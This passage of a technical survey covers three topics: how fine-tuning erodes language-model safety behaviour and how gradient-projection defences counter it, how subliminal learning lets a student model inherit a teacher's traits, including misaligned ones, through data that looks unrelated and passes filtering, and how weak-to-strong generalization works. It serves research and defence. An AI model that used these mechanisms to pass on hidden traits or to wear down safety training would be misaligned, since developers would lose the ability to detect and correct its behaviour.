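The proof of the law has a gap. It allows for an error of order $t^3$ in the harm, and at small $t$ that is larger than $t^4$. One can close the gap by requiring the gradient to leave every safety output $h$ unchanged to first order, not just the leading directions. Each output then changes by

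$$\frac{t^2}{2}\left(\nabla h\cdot Hg+g^\top\nabla^2h\,g\right),$$

and harm, which is quadratic in this change, grows as $t^4$. But the second term, the curvature of the safety output itself, is missing from the published formula, and it can add to the drift or cancel it.

Springer and colleagues tested two parts of the theory on Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B. They confirmed that $F$, estimated from 100 safe answers, has a few large eigenvalues and many small ones. They also fine-tuned the models on seven datasets and computed $\Delta\theta^\top F\,\Delta\theta$, where $\Delta\theta$ is the total change in the weights after fine-tuning. When all weights were trainable, this score mostly separated the benign datasets from bad medical and financial advice and from openly harmful data, but it missed one set of 100 Alpaca examples chosen to damage safety. When the models were fine-tuned with LoRA,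 the score had no clear relation to harm.

A score computed after training can't show whether the overlap existed at the first step or developed later. The paper did not measure the coupling or check the fourth power. Its results also fit poorly with the claim that safety loss is inevitable. Fine-tuning on 100 school mathematics problems raised Qwen's harmfulness score from 1.24 to 3.42 on a scale from 1 to 5, but raised Llama's only from 1.11 to 1.38. With LoRA, Llama's score was 1.10.

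To test the law, one would measure the divergence on refusals after 1, 2, 4 and 8 small steps. The share of harmful answers is unsuitable because it barely changes until the model is close to changing its answer, and then levels off.

### Curvature with and without changing features

It is tempting to read the law as a failure of linear models, since a linearized model has no curvature. But that is true only of its outputs. Its loss is curved. For squared loss,

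$$H=\sum_i\nabla f(x_i)\,\nabla f(x_i)^\top+\sum_i\big(f(x_i)-y_i\big)\,\nabla^2f(x_i).$$

A linearized model keeps the first sum and loses only the second. The first sum is enough to cause drift.

Fine-tuning can change a protected output even when the initial gradient is orthogonal to the safety direction, as a linear model with two weights shows. The weights, $w$ and $s$, both start at zero, and $s$ is itself the protected output. One training example has output $w+s$, another has output $2w-s$, and both targets are 1. At the start, the two examples push $s$ equally hard in opposite directions, so the total gradient has no component along $s$. But $2w$ grows faster than $w$, so the second example's error shrinks faster and its downward push on $s$ weakens. The protected output then rises, at first as about $1.5t^2$ in training time $t$, and ends at 1/3. If harm is the square of this change,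 it initially grows as $t^4$, even though the model's features can't change.

Even in a linearized model, fine-tuning can therefore change safety behavior when the safety outputs' gradients are orthogonal to the total fine-tuning gradient. The behavior is completely protected if those gradients are orthogonal to the gradient of every individual fine-tuning output, which makes the NTK between safety and fine-tuning inputs zero. This condition is very demanding for a language model, because every possible token at every position counts as an output. A hundred answers of 100 tokens each, with a vocabulary of 50,000, have 500 million outputs.

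Harm that occurs even under this condition has to come from changing features, as it did in the small network.

*On the Theory of Continual Learning with Gradient Descent for Neural Networks* (2025) proves that plain gradient descent in the kernel regime, where features stay fixed, can keep forgetting arbitrarily small with the right combination of network width, number of new examples and early stopping.

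### Which kind of harm the experiments show

Most of the evidence from language models is compatible with fixed features. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues, 2025) compared the main directions of weight change from alignment training, mathematics training and training on harmful answers in five Llama and Qwen models. Every pair overlapped more than random subspaces would. In the aligned models, the strongest overlap was between mathematics and harmful training. These results describe the total weight change after training, not the first gradients, but they make it doubtful that ordinary tasks start out orthogonal to safety.

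Guo and colleagues argue against overlap as the main cause. They ranked Alpaca examples by how closely their gradients resembled the gradient of harmful training, then trained Llama on the 100 that resembled it least. This selection helped, but harmful answers still rose to 52.7%, compared with 76.2% for a random 100. A second ranking method helped less, and for one version of the model its "safe" examples did more harm than random ones. However, the least similar examples in a dataset needn't be orthogonal to the harmful gradient. The ranking also compares whole examples with one reference direction, and the two-weight model shows that such a comparison can miss a lot.

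They also found that the Fisher matrix for refusals changed during fine-tuning. In one module of the last layer, its largest eigenvalue rose 11.2-fold. This doesn't settle whether the model's features changed. The matrix consists of gradients of the refusals' log-probabilities, and each gradient is a prediction error multiplied by the gradients of the logits. A model that refuses confidently makes almost no error. Once its refusals become less likely, the error grows, and the eigenvalue grows with it even if the logits' gradients are fixed. A larger error alone would have raised the eigenvalues in every layer, and in the middle layers they fell, but that could be because the errors also shifted to different tokens.

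The loss of safety was easy to reverse. After training on 100 Alpaca examples, ten safety examples brought harmful answers back to zero. In the Llama model previously trained on 10,000 refusals, starting each answer with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" cut harmful answers from 59.6% to 2.1%. The fine-tuned model could evidently still detect harmful requests, but it had become more likely to begin by complying. A fixed kernel could produce that shift, because nearly all of Alpaca's answers comply and the harmful requests use the same chat format. Huang and colleagues' theory also predicts loss of alignment while assuming that the kernel's ratios stay stable.

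The clearest evidence that features change comes from much smaller networks. *Generalisation Guarantees for Continual Learning with Orthogonal Gradient Descent* (Bennani, Doan and Sugiyama, 2020) studies a method that stores the gradients of a network's outputs on old tasks and removes those directions from every later update. The paper proves that a linearized model trained this way keeps its outputs on all the stored examples. But when real networks were trained on a series of tasks with increasingly rotated handwritten digits, accuracy on earlier tasks fell by 17.8 points on average. Recomputing the stored gradients after each task reduced the drop to 8.6 points, so outdated gradients had caused about half of the original drop.

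Recomputing made no difference on two photograph datasets. Accuracy fell by about 21 points on one and 13 on the other, with or without it. Bennani and colleagues think the kernel changed less there because the networks had more weights per example. If so, the remaining loss must have another cause, perhaps that the theorem covers only stored examples and memory was limited.

### Defences that project gradients

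The same method could protect safety training by removing any component along the safety directions from each fine-tuning step. Springer and colleagues warn that such defences give only temporary protection, because curvature bends the weights' path back toward those directions. That criticism applies when a developer checks the gradient only once, at the start. If the defence projects every step, the weights never move along the original safety directions, and the drift $\tfrac{t^2}{2}PHg$ can't occur. The remaining danger is that the safety directions themselves change.

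The small network shows how much this matters. Its task output again rises to 2.

| Defence | Protected output at the end |
|---|---|
| None | 1.60 |
| Remove the safety output's initial gradient direction from every step | 0.83 |
| Remove its current gradient direction from every step | 1 |

With the outdated direction, the error is smaller and has the opposite sign. Lanzillotta, Singh and colleagues (2023) proved the general version in *Towards guarantees for parameter isolation in continual learning*. If training on the old task ended at a minimum, updates orthogonal to that task's output gradients cause no forgetting to second order in the weight change. Higher-order terms can still cause forgetting, so the guarantee holds only for small weight changes.

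Lanzillotta and colleagues also analyse a stricter constraint that avoids this limit. It requires each layer's weight change to give zero when multiplied by that layer's stored activations. The first layer's output on a stored input then stays the same, so the second layer receives the same input and its output also stays the same, and so on through the network. This holds however far the weights move. In the small network, the constraint freezes $b$ and $a_2$ and leaves $a_1$ free to learn the task.

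*A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (2025) confines fine-tuning to a null space computed from a few hundred prompts. This projection lowered the harmful score after fine-tuning from 52% to 3.6%, and lowered task accuracy only from 28.6% to 28.0%. *AsFT* (2025) penalizes weight changes perpendicular to the direction of alignment training. As the penalty grew, harmful scores fell and task accuracy held up. *RefusalGuard* (2026) preserves the geometry of the internal representations behind refusals. After training on school mathematics, it left models much safer than plain LoRA did. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) instead constrains the safety updates, removing the directions that matter for general ability.

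Ponkshe and colleagues got a much worse result from projection. They fine-tuned models on a mixture of mathematics and harmful answers, then removed the main directions of alignment training from the finished update. Harmfulness and mathematical ability fell together. Removing random directions reduced harmfulness about as fast and preserved more mathematical ability. They conclude that defences based on linear subspaces are fundamentally limited.

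The two findings are compatible because deleting part of a finished update also deletes whatever the model learned along those directions, while a constraint during training lets it learn the task another way. The successful projection also came from prompts rather than from the weight change that alignment training produced. That weight change mixes safety with everything else the model learned at that stage. An exact null space protects only the inputs used to compute it, so a developer would still have to test the model on harmful requests very different from those few hundred prompts.

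## How far the one-step theorem of subliminal learning holds

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a language model trained on another model's outputs can take on that model's traits, even when the outputs seem unrelated to those traits. They called this **subliminal learning** and explained it with a theorem about one small gradient step. The theorem is correct and easy to prove, but most of the language-model experiments do not meet its assumptions.

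### A preference passed on through numbers

In the standard experiment, the experimenters use a system prompt (an instruction placed before the conversation) to tell one model, the teacher, that it loves cats. They ask the teacher to continue lists of numbers, and they discard any answer that contains anything but numbers. They then fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on about 10,000 of the remaining answers and ask it to name its favourite animal.

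Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, found that Qwen2.5-7B named cats in 2% of its answers before this training and 68% after. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, used the same model with different settings and saw the rate rise from 3.1% to 91.1%. Their control student, trained on lists from a teacher without the cat prompt, stayed at 2.9%.

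The student has to start from the same model as the teacher. When Blank and colleagues trained Qwen models of four other sizes on the 7B model's number lists, their preference for cats changed by between −3.7 and +0.7 points. Code and written reasoning can also carry traits, including misaligned behaviour. Developers often train models on other models' outputs, and filtering those outputs for visible signs of a bad trait would not remove this kind of signal.

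Cloud and colleagues also found the effect in a small network that classifies handwritten digits. The network has ten outputs for the digits and three auxiliary outputs. The teacher trains on labelled digits, using only the ten digit outputs. The student starts from the same random weights as the teacher and trains only to match the teacher's auxiliary outputs on meaningless inputs such as random noise. The student then classifies more than 50% of real digits correctly, where guessing would give 10%.

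### Why one step moves the student towards the teacher

Let $\theta_0$ be the shared starting weights, and suppose training has moved the teacher to $\theta_0+\Delta$. Let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives, at $\theta_0$, of all the outputs that the student will imitate. To first order, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by $J\Delta$. If the student minimizes half the squared difference, its gradient is $-J^\top J\Delta$, and a plain gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ is

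$$\delta=\eta\,J^\top J\,\Delta.$$

The inner product of this step with the teacher's displacement is

$$\Delta\cdot\delta=\eta\,\Delta^\top J^\top J\,\Delta=\eta\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2\ge 0.$$

A small enough step therefore brings the student closer to the teacher, unless $\Delta$ has no effect on the imitated outputs. The proof doesn't use the meaning of the inputs.

To get from weights to behaviour, suppose the teacher's displacement was itself one small gradient step on some loss $L$, so that $\Delta=-\varepsilon\nabla L$. The student's step then changes that loss by

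$$\nabla L\cdot\delta=-\frac{\eta}{\varepsilon}\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2\le 0.$$

This is why imitating auxiliary outputs on noise can teach a network to classify digits. The argument also works for text, where the usual loss puts another positive semidefinite matrix (a matrix $A$ with $v^\top A v \ge 0$ for every vector $v$) between $J^\top$ and $J$. Training on sampled words instead of full probabilities adds noise to the gradient but doesn't change its average.

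The guarantee covers the displacement as a whole, so the student can still move individual weights in the wrong direction. For example, if one weight is for skill at arithmetic, another is for a preference for cats, and the teacher has increased both by 1, then $\Delta=(1,1)$. If $J=(2,-1)$, the student's step is proportional to $(2,-1)$, which has a positive component along $\Delta$ but moves the cat weight in the wrong direction. A teacher that has learned several things can therefore pass on one of them and the opposite of another. The theorem also puts no lower limit on the size of the effect.

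### Many steps and a distant teacher

Taking many steps does no harm by itself. In the linearized model, $J$ stays fixed, and after training for time $t$ the student has moved by

$$\big(I-e^{-tJ^\top J}\big)\Delta.$$

This matrix is symmetric with eigenvalues between 0 and 1, so the student's total movement never has a negative component along $\Delta$. The guarantee can fail only if $J$ changes during training, which is the problem of kernel drift.

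Such a failure can occur with a single weight $w$. Suppose the imitated output is $w^2$ and both models start at $w=1$. If the teacher moves to 0.9, the student also moves to 0.9. But if the teacher moves to $-3$, its output is 9, and the student matches that output exactly by moving to $+3$, in the opposite direction from the teacher.

Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, tested this by raising the teacher's learning rate so that the teacher moved further from the starting point it shared with the student. They used a digit classifier with six auxiliary outputs and a simulated quantum circuit trained in much the same way. In both, the student's accuracy rose at first because a better-trained teacher gives a stronger signal. It then fell, which they attribute to the breakdown of the linear approximation.

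They also tested how much a student can pick up from a teacher's outputs on an ordinary task. They trained a teacher to confuse trousers with sandals in pictures of clothing, then trained the student to match only the teacher's answers about digits. For each network they calculated $\chi$, the share of the teacher's relevant displacement that the student would recover if the linearized model were exact. With all 5,000 digit images, $\chi$ was 0.45 for a narrow ordinary network and 0.95 for the quantum circuit. The ordinary network's student confused the two classes 41% as often as its teacher did, and the quantum circuit's student did so 95% as often. This close match is a rare quantitative success for a linear theory, although the ordinary network's two figures are each uncertain by about 0.16. In wider ordinary networks, both $\chi$ and the transfer were smaller, and in convolutional networks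 both were close to zero.

### The cross-task kernel

Li and colleagues follow the student's predictions instead of its weights. Let $z$ be the class outputs and $h$ the auxiliary ones, which they call ghost outputs. The **cross-task kernel**

$$K_{zh}(x,u)=\nabla_\theta z(x)\cdot\nabla_\theta h(u)$$

is the NTK between the class outputs for a digit $x$ and the ghost outputs on a noise input $u$. If the teacher took one step on $x$ with learning rate $\eta_T$, and the student then takes one step on $u$, the student's class outputs change by

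$$\Delta z(x)\approx-\eta\,\eta_T\,K_{zh}K_{zh}^\top\,\nabla_z\ell,$$

where $\ell$ is the teacher's loss on $x$. Since $K_{zh}K_{zh}^\top$ is positive semidefinite, the loss on $x$ cannot rise to first order. This is the one-step theorem again, expressed in terms of outputs.

The kernel also factors into $W_z\,K_g\,W_h^\top$, where $W_z$ and $W_h$ are the last-layer weights for the two kinds of output and $K_g$ is the kernel of the hidden layers they share. Li and colleagues derived three predictions from this and tested them on a network with 100 hidden neurons. The teacher reached about 96% accuracy.

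| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| Transfer requires shared starting weights | 75.2% accuracy with the same start, 9.5% with a different one |
| Too few ghost outputs limit the transfer | Accuracy rose steeply from 1 to 10 outputs, then levelled off at no more than about 83% |
| Random noise transfers more than structured inputs | Noise did best, real digits did worse, and a constant image was among the worst |

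The first two results fit the theory well, but the explanation of the third is less convincing. Li and colleagues suggest that $K_g$ nearly vanishes between the digits used for imitation and those used for testing, but two sets of digit images should be unusually closely related. They compared accuracies, which can't confirm that $K_g$ nearly vanishes. A simpler explanation is that noise varies in every direction, so it reveals more independent components of $\Delta$.

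Their extension to many steps is also incomplete. They separate a positive semidefinite term from the effects of kernel drift and of the teacher's other training examples, then assume without proof that those effects are noise that averages out. Their formula also omits the distance the student has already covered.

In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) measured gradient alignment over a full training run. Their students matched three auxiliary outputs and reached an average accuracy of 55.3% over 100 runs. The imitation gradient had a positive cosine with the gradient of the digit loss on 78% of steps, but the cosine averaged only 0.0075. Two random directions in the space of the network's roughly 270,000 weights would typically have a cosine of about 0.002 in size, with either sign equally likely.

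That slight tilt seems to produce the whole effect. When Kitkana and Arora removed from each step the component that lowered the digit loss, accuracy fell to 10.1%, though the student matched the auxiliary outputs as well as before. They did not change steps that raised the digit loss, which biased the test against the student. Removing the component in both directions would have been fairer.

### A teacher whose weights have not moved

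The theorem doesn't directly apply to the cat experiment. The teacher there has a system prompt but the same weights as the student, so $\Delta$ is zero. To apply the argument, one has to find some other change to the model that has the same effect as the prompt.

Blank and colleagues propose that the preference is carried by a **steering vector**, a fixed vector added to the model's activations. They estimated it by averaging the difference in activations with and without the cat prompt. The preference barely transferred when they removed this vector from the teacher as it wrote its lists, but it did transfer when they used the vector in place of the prompt. Fine-tuning shifted the student's activations in a similar direction, and undoing that shift removed more than half of the effect. Preferences for animals whose vectors couldn't steer the original model generally didn't transfer.

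The proof needs little change to fit this account. Let $v$ be the steering vector and $J$ the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the activations. The direction that reduces the student's loss is $J^\top Jv$, which cannot have a negative component along $v$. Blank and colleagues measured this component and found it small but consistent. Fine-tuning changes weights, however, not activations, so whether the student acquires the vector depends on how the optimizer translates this small component into weight changes.

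### Low-rank training, Adam and plain gradient descent

Blank and colleagues tested this on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The preference transferred when they trained a low-rank correction (LoRA) with Adam. It did not transfer when they trained all the weights, or when they used plain SGD, even when they chose a learning rate that reached a similar training loss.

The theorem is about plain gradient steps on all the weights, yet the effect was missing where the theorem applies best and appeared where its guarantee is in doubt. The failures don't contradict the theorem, because a component that is never negative can still be too small to notice. But if the choice of optimizer decides whether anything transfers, the theorem can't be the full explanation.

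Adam multiplies each weight's gradient by its own positive factor. If $P$ is the diagonal matrix of these factors, the step is $\eta PJ^\top J\Delta$, and its inner product with $\Delta$ can be negative. For example, if $J=(3,-1,-1)$ and $\Delta=(1,1,1)$, the plain gradient step is proportional to $(3,-1,-1)$, whose inner product with $\Delta$ is 1. Adam's first step keeps only the signs, $(1,-1,-1)$, and the inner product is $-1$, so the student's weights move away from the teacher's even though its output still moves towards the teacher's.

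A preconditioned step keeps its guarantee if the teacher's step used the same fixed $P$. In that case $\Delta=-\varepsilon P\nabla L$, the factors cancel, and

$$\nabla L\cdot\delta=-\frac{\eta}{\varepsilon}\,\Delta^\top P^{-1}P\,J^\top J\,\Delta=-\frac{\eta}{\varepsilon}\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2.$$

The theorem's conclusion can fail even when both models are trained with Adam, because Adam computes its scaling factors from the gradients, and the two models have different gradients. In the example, $\Delta$ could be Adam's first step on a loss with gradient $(-1,-1,-1)$. The student's Adam step would raise that loss, while a plain gradient step would lower it.

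LoRA also acts as a preconditioner. It usually starts with one of its two small matrices at zero and the other, $A$, at random values. The first step of plain gradient descent then changes the full weight matrix in proportion to $GA^\top A$, where $G$ is the ordinary gradient. The average of $A^\top A$ over these random values is proportional to the identity matrix, so the guarantee holds on average at the start. This argument doesn't explain why LoRA should work better than training all the weights.

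Other experiments contradict the finding about SGD. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found similar transfer with SGD, Muon and AdamW (a variant of Adam), though Blank and colleagues could not reproduce this with the same settings. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) then found that SGD with LoRA transferred two animal preferences at least as strongly as AdamW, but at a learning rate several hundred times larger. SGD therefore seems able to transfer a preference if tuned carefully.

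An experiment by Blank and colleagues suggests why SGD needs the tuning. A small fraction of LoRA's parameters have very large gradients, which dominate SGD's updates. When the researchers froze the 10% of parameters with the largest gradients and gave all the others the same learning rate, the preference transferred. Adam may therefore help mainly by limiting the effect of these large gradients.

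The results of training all the weights are harder to explain. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, AdamW produced no transfer at any of eight learning rates, but SGD produced some, though less than with LoRA. This fits the theorem better than the earlier results did, since the guarantee holds for plain gradient steps and not for AdamW. But the paper also cites other work that found transfer with all weights trainable, so low rank is evidently not a strict requirement. Feng found it only with far more than 10,000 examples, and Morgulis and Hewitt found it with Adam when a steering vector had biased the teacher.

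A lower LoRA rank is not always better, either. Nief and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with LoRA matrices of different ranks and measured how often it then named the teacher's animal.

| Animal | Before training | Rank 2 | Rank 8 | Rank 32 | Rank 128 | Rank 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 9.5% | 10.7% | 39.0% | 12.3% | 1.4% | 1.8% |
| Eagle | 4.7% | 16.6% | 22.8% | 21.1% | 71.9% | 6.5% |
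| Owl | 1.3% | 0.8% | 10.9% | 16.1% | 13.5% | 0.9% |
| Wolf | 8.9% | 1.0% | 20.8% | 50.4% | 37.1% | 10.3% |

Nothing in the one-step theorem predicts these peaks, or why they come at different ranks for different animals.

### The teacher as a near-random network

Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, argue instead that the link between the teacher's preference and the numbers it writes is usually accidental. A link based on meaning would be a model told to love cats writing more nines because cats proverbially have nine lives. In their view, the teacher acts almost like a random network that turns each prompt into an arbitrary change in the numbers. A student with the same weights has the same accidental links, so training on the numbers can lead it back to the preference.

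To test whether accidental links carry the preference, Hadley and Gultepe added random noise to the weights of Gemma 2B and Llama-3.1-8B and used the same noisy copy as both teacher and student. If meaningful associations carried the preference, noise should have weakened the transfer. Instead, the transfer became 1.9 times as strong in Gemma and 1.3 times as strong in Llama. They acknowledge that this shows only that transfer is sensitive to noise, not that accidental links carry the preference in the original models.

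Their results also conflict with the steering-vector account. Students of steered teachers reproduced the teacher's vector, but students of prompted teachers did not. Training only a steering vector on a prompted teacher's lists also failed to pass on the preference reliably. Part of the conflict may come from how the two teams built their vectors. Hadley and Gultepe used the model's activations when it was asked to talk about an animal, while Blank and colleagues used the effect of the cat prompt on number tasks. This difference can't explain why the trained vectors failed, since training could have found any direction. The teams also used mostly different models, and results vary a lot even on the same model. Nief and colleagues saw almost no transfer in Llama-3.1-8B, while Hadley and Gultepe saw preferences close to 100%.

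The random-network account conflicts more with explanations based on meaning than with the theorem. The proof works for any $J$, including that of a random network, and both accounts require the teacher and student to share a starting point. They differ on how smooth the link between teacher and student is. Hadley and Gultepe suggest that random networks have chaotic loss landscapes, in which a linear approximation would hold only for very small changes. One could test this by adding different noise to the teacher's and student's starting points and gradually increasing it. Transfer should weaken smoothly as the noise grows if the linear account is right, but disappear almost at once if the link is chaotic.

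### Which parts of the linear account survive

The theorem shows that unrelated-looking data can transmit a trait, and no later experiment weakens that conclusion. In small digit classifiers, its mechanism also operates in full training runs with Adam, where the formal guarantee no longer holds. In language models, the teacher and student must still share a starting point, and there is still a weak but consistent gradient towards the teacher's steering vector. The theory doesn't predict how strong the effect will be, and nobody has shown that the first-order component accounts for all of it.

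A kernel between inputs also helps explain why the effect depends on context. Nief and colleagues trained a student with Qwen's default system prompt on lists from a teacher with a preference for owls. With a rank-64 LoRA, the student named owls 21% of the time with that system prompt and 1% with no system prompt. When they switched on the LoRA correction only at the word "Qwen" in the prompt, most of the effect remained for the animals they tested. Training changes what the model computes at words that the training data and the test question share, so a safety test with a different system prompt from the one used in training could miss an inherited trait.

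Weakening the gradient's tilt towards the trait may not be enough to prevent transfer. Kitkana and Arora tried a published defence that keeps the student's outputs close to their starting values early in training, then gradually loosens this constraint. The student's accuracy on digits fell only from 55% to 49%. Removing the tilt completely worked, but it required the trait's gradient, which a developer would not have for a trait nobody has noticed. A developer could use a teacher with different pretraining without knowing about the trait, but this would not stop the student from learning a trait that the data express openly.

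## Weak-to-strong generalization with fixed and with learned features

In subliminal learning, a student picks up unintended traits from its teacher. **Weak-to-strong generalization**, by contrast, occurs when a strong model trained on a weaker supervisor's labels outperforms that supervisor. Developers who train very capable models on human judgements need this to happen, because people will sometimes be wrong when they rate work such as a million lines of code, and a model that reproduced their ratings exactly would repeat their mistakes. Most theories of weak-to-strong generalization assume that the strong model's features stay fixed.

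### The original experiments

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) used a small language model in place of the human supervisor. They fine-tuned it on correct labels, had it label new examples, and fine-tuned a larger model, the student, on those labels. All the models belonged to OpenAI's GPT-4 family. Burns and colleagues also fine-tuned the larger model on correct labels, which gives a ceiling for the student's score. If the supervisor scores 60%, the student scores 70% and the ceiling is 80%, the student has recovered half of the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling.

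| Task | Share of the gap recovered by plain fine-tuning | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language classification tasks | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | Rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers. With the smallest supervisor and largest student, the median rose from about 25% to nearly 80% |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, up to 40% or more when supervisor and student were close in size | Passing the labels through models of intermediate size |
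| Predicting which chatbot answer people prefer | About 10%, almost never over 20% | First training the student to predict the text of the conversations, which added 10 to 20 points |

The weakest results were on the task closest to alignment training, since developers use such preference predictions as a reward.

### Why disagreement can measure improvement

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, explain the gain with a short geometric argument. Pretraining fixes the student's features, and fine-tuning trains only a simple function on top of them, such as the last layer. Let $V$ be the set of functions the student can compute in this way, $f$ the truth, $w$ the supervisor, and $s$ the function in $V$ closest to $w$. Write $\lVert g\rVert^2$ for the average of $g^2$ over inputs and $\langle g,h\rangle$ for the average of $gh$.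 For any three functions,

$$\lVert w-f\rVert^2=\lVert s-f\rVert^2+\lVert w-s\rVert^2+2\langle f-s,\;s-w\rangle.$$

The theorem assumes that $V$ contains $f$ and is convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of any two of its members. The student could therefore move a fraction $t$ of the way from $s$ to $f$ without leaving $V$. Since $s$ is already as close to $w$ as possible, this move can't reduce the distance to $w$, so

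$$2t\,\langle f-s,\;s-w\rangle+t^2\lVert f-s\rVert^2\ge 0.$$

Dividing by $t$ and letting it shrink to zero shows that the inner product isn't negative. This gives the bound

$$\lVert s-f\rVert^2\le\lVert w-f\rVert^2-\lVert w-s\rVert^2.$$

The student's squared error is at most the supervisor's squared error minus the disagreement between student and supervisor. If the supervisor's error is 0.30 and the disagreement is 0.10, the student's error is at most 0.20.

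When training changes only a linear last layer, the student can also move directly away from $f$, so the inner product has to be zero and the student's error is exactly 0.20. The student's features can't express 0.10 of the supervisor's error, and that part disappears. They can express the remaining 0.20, and the student copies all of it.

Charikar and colleagues trained last layers on synthetic data, molecular properties, essay scores and French reviews, with students of up to 335 million parameters. The student's gain over its supervisor closely tracked its disagreement with the supervisor. They also used the bound to choose among eight students with different supervisors, picking the one with the smallest difference between supervisor error and disagreement. This found the best student on two of three molecule datasets. On one of them, the difference was often negative. Since it is supposed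 to bound the student's squared error, which cannot be negative, the theorem's assumptions did not hold exactly.

The most doubtful assumption is that the student's features can express the truth. Let $w_\perp$ and $f_\perp$ be the parts of the supervisor and the truth that they cannot express. For a linear last layer, the gain is then

$$\lVert w-s\rVert^2-2\langle w_\perp,f_\perp\rangle.$$

If the supervisor is right about something that the student can't represent, the second term is positive and disagreement overstates the gain. If the supervisor is perfect, all the disagreement is lost accuracy. Charikar and colleagues saw this when they swapped the weak and strong networks, which mirrored their plots. They also saw it without a swap when they pretrained on too little data, because the larger network then learned worse features than the smaller one.

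*Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the bound to cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. It also relaxes the convexity assumption by letting the student be a weighted average of $k$ strong models, with an error term that vanishes as $k$ grows.

### Where convexity fails

Once training changes the features of a nonlinear network, $V$ is generally not convex, because the average of two networks with 100 neurons each usually needs 200 neurons. The student that best fits the labels can then be worse than its supervisor, even if $V$ contains the truth.

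A model with one weight $u$ is enough to show this. Suppose the model outputs $u$ on one input and $u^2$ on another, and the correct output is 1 on both, so $u=1$ fits both exactly. The supervisor outputs $-0.1$ on the first input and 1 on the second, so its average squared error is 0.605.

| Student starts from | Ends at | Disagreement | Student's error | Limit if $V$ were convex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
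| $u=0.5$ | 0.65 | 0.448 | 0.228 | 0.157 |
| $u=0$ | −0.75 | 0.307 | 1.63 | 0.298 |

The student that starts from 0 finds the best possible fit to the supervisor but has almost three times the supervisor's error. The other student gets stuck at a worse fit to the supervisor but is closer to the truth. Neither satisfies the bound, and which of them improves on the supervisor depends on the starting point. A theory of fine-tuned networks therefore has to include the effect of pretraining on the weights.

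Making the network wider doesn't restore a useful guarantee. The functions that infinitely wide two-layer networks can compute form a convex set, but the set is so large that it contains a close copy of almost any supervisor. The best fit is then the supervisor itself, so the student neither disagrees with it nor improves on it. Burns and colleagues likewise expect a student that fits unlimited weak labels to imitate its supervisor perfectly. Large averages of strong models would probably have the same problem.

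Charikar and colleagues tried a non-convex $V$ by adding a nonlinear function after the last layer. The gain still matched the disagreement, but they kept the features below that layer frozen.

### Fixed features and early stopping

If a student can copy its supervisor perfectly, any gain must come from limits on the data or on training. Wu and Sahai (2024), in *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting*, analysed linear classifiers with more parameters than examples. Their inputs follow a spiked covariance model, in which a few directions vary much more than the rest. The supervisor and student both fit their labels exactly with the smallest possible weights, but they differ in how strongly their features emphasize the useful directions. In some settings the supervisor does little better than guessing, yet the student's accuracy keeps rising as it receives more of the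 supervisor's labels. The student fits the wrong labels too, but mostly through directions that hardly affect its predictions on new inputs. If the two models have the same features, the gain disappears, so a model can't improve in this way by labelling data for itself.

Medvedev and colleagues (2025) proved that weak-to-strong generalization can occur even if both models are random feature models that differ only in width. Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, calculated the errors in this setup more precisely. The supervisor trains on unlimited correct data, so its only flaw is its limited width. The student is infinitely wide and starts from zero. If $\psi_i$ and $e_i$ are the eigenvalues and eigenfunctions of its kernel, then after training for time $t$ on the supervisor's outputs it computes

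$$s_t(x)=\sum_i\big(1-e^{-\psi_it}\big)\,\langle w,e_i\rangle\,e_i(x).$$

If the student trains indefinitely, it reproduces $w$ exactly, so it can improve on the supervisor only by stopping early, and only if it learns the true function faster than it learns the supervisor's errors. Suppose the true function is a single eigenfunction of size 1 with eigenvalue 1. The supervisor gets it right but adds an error of 0.30 along another eigenfunction. The table gives the student's error.

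| Eigenvalue of the supervisor's error | $t=1$ | $t=5$ | $t=100$ | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.0008 | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

If the teacher's error lies along a weak eigenfunction, stopping training at the right time almost removes it from the student. The student learns an error along a strong eigenfunction before it learns the true function, and no stopping time brings the student's own error below 0.30.

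A narrow random feature supervisor makes most of its errors along weak eigenfunctions, but it also systematically underestimates the truth. In the simplest case, a supervisor that leaves 10% of the variance unexplained predicts only 90% of the correct value, on average over its random features. The student copies this 10% shortfall, which alone leaves 1% of the variance unexplained (the square of 10%). In general, if the truth has size 1, the student's error is at least the square of the supervisor's. Medvedev and colleagues first proved this limit. Oliveira and Paquette showed that stopping the student's training at the right time brings its error within a constant factor of the limit, if the truth is a polynomial of a single degree (a spherical harmonic) and the supervisor is wide enough to learn it. Their result assumes that the random features behave like Gaussian ones, an assumption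 their simulations support.

The gain can be much smaller for other targets. In one example, the target is a degree-two polynomial plus a small degree-four term, and the supervisor is only wide enough to learn the degree-two part. The student then improves on the supervisor by at most a constant factor, even if training stops at the best time, because the supervisor's labels contain almost no information about the degree-four term. If the supervisor can learn both terms, the student always gains something, but it may have to train so long to learn the small term that it also copies the supervisor's errors on the large one.

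### Theories in which the features change

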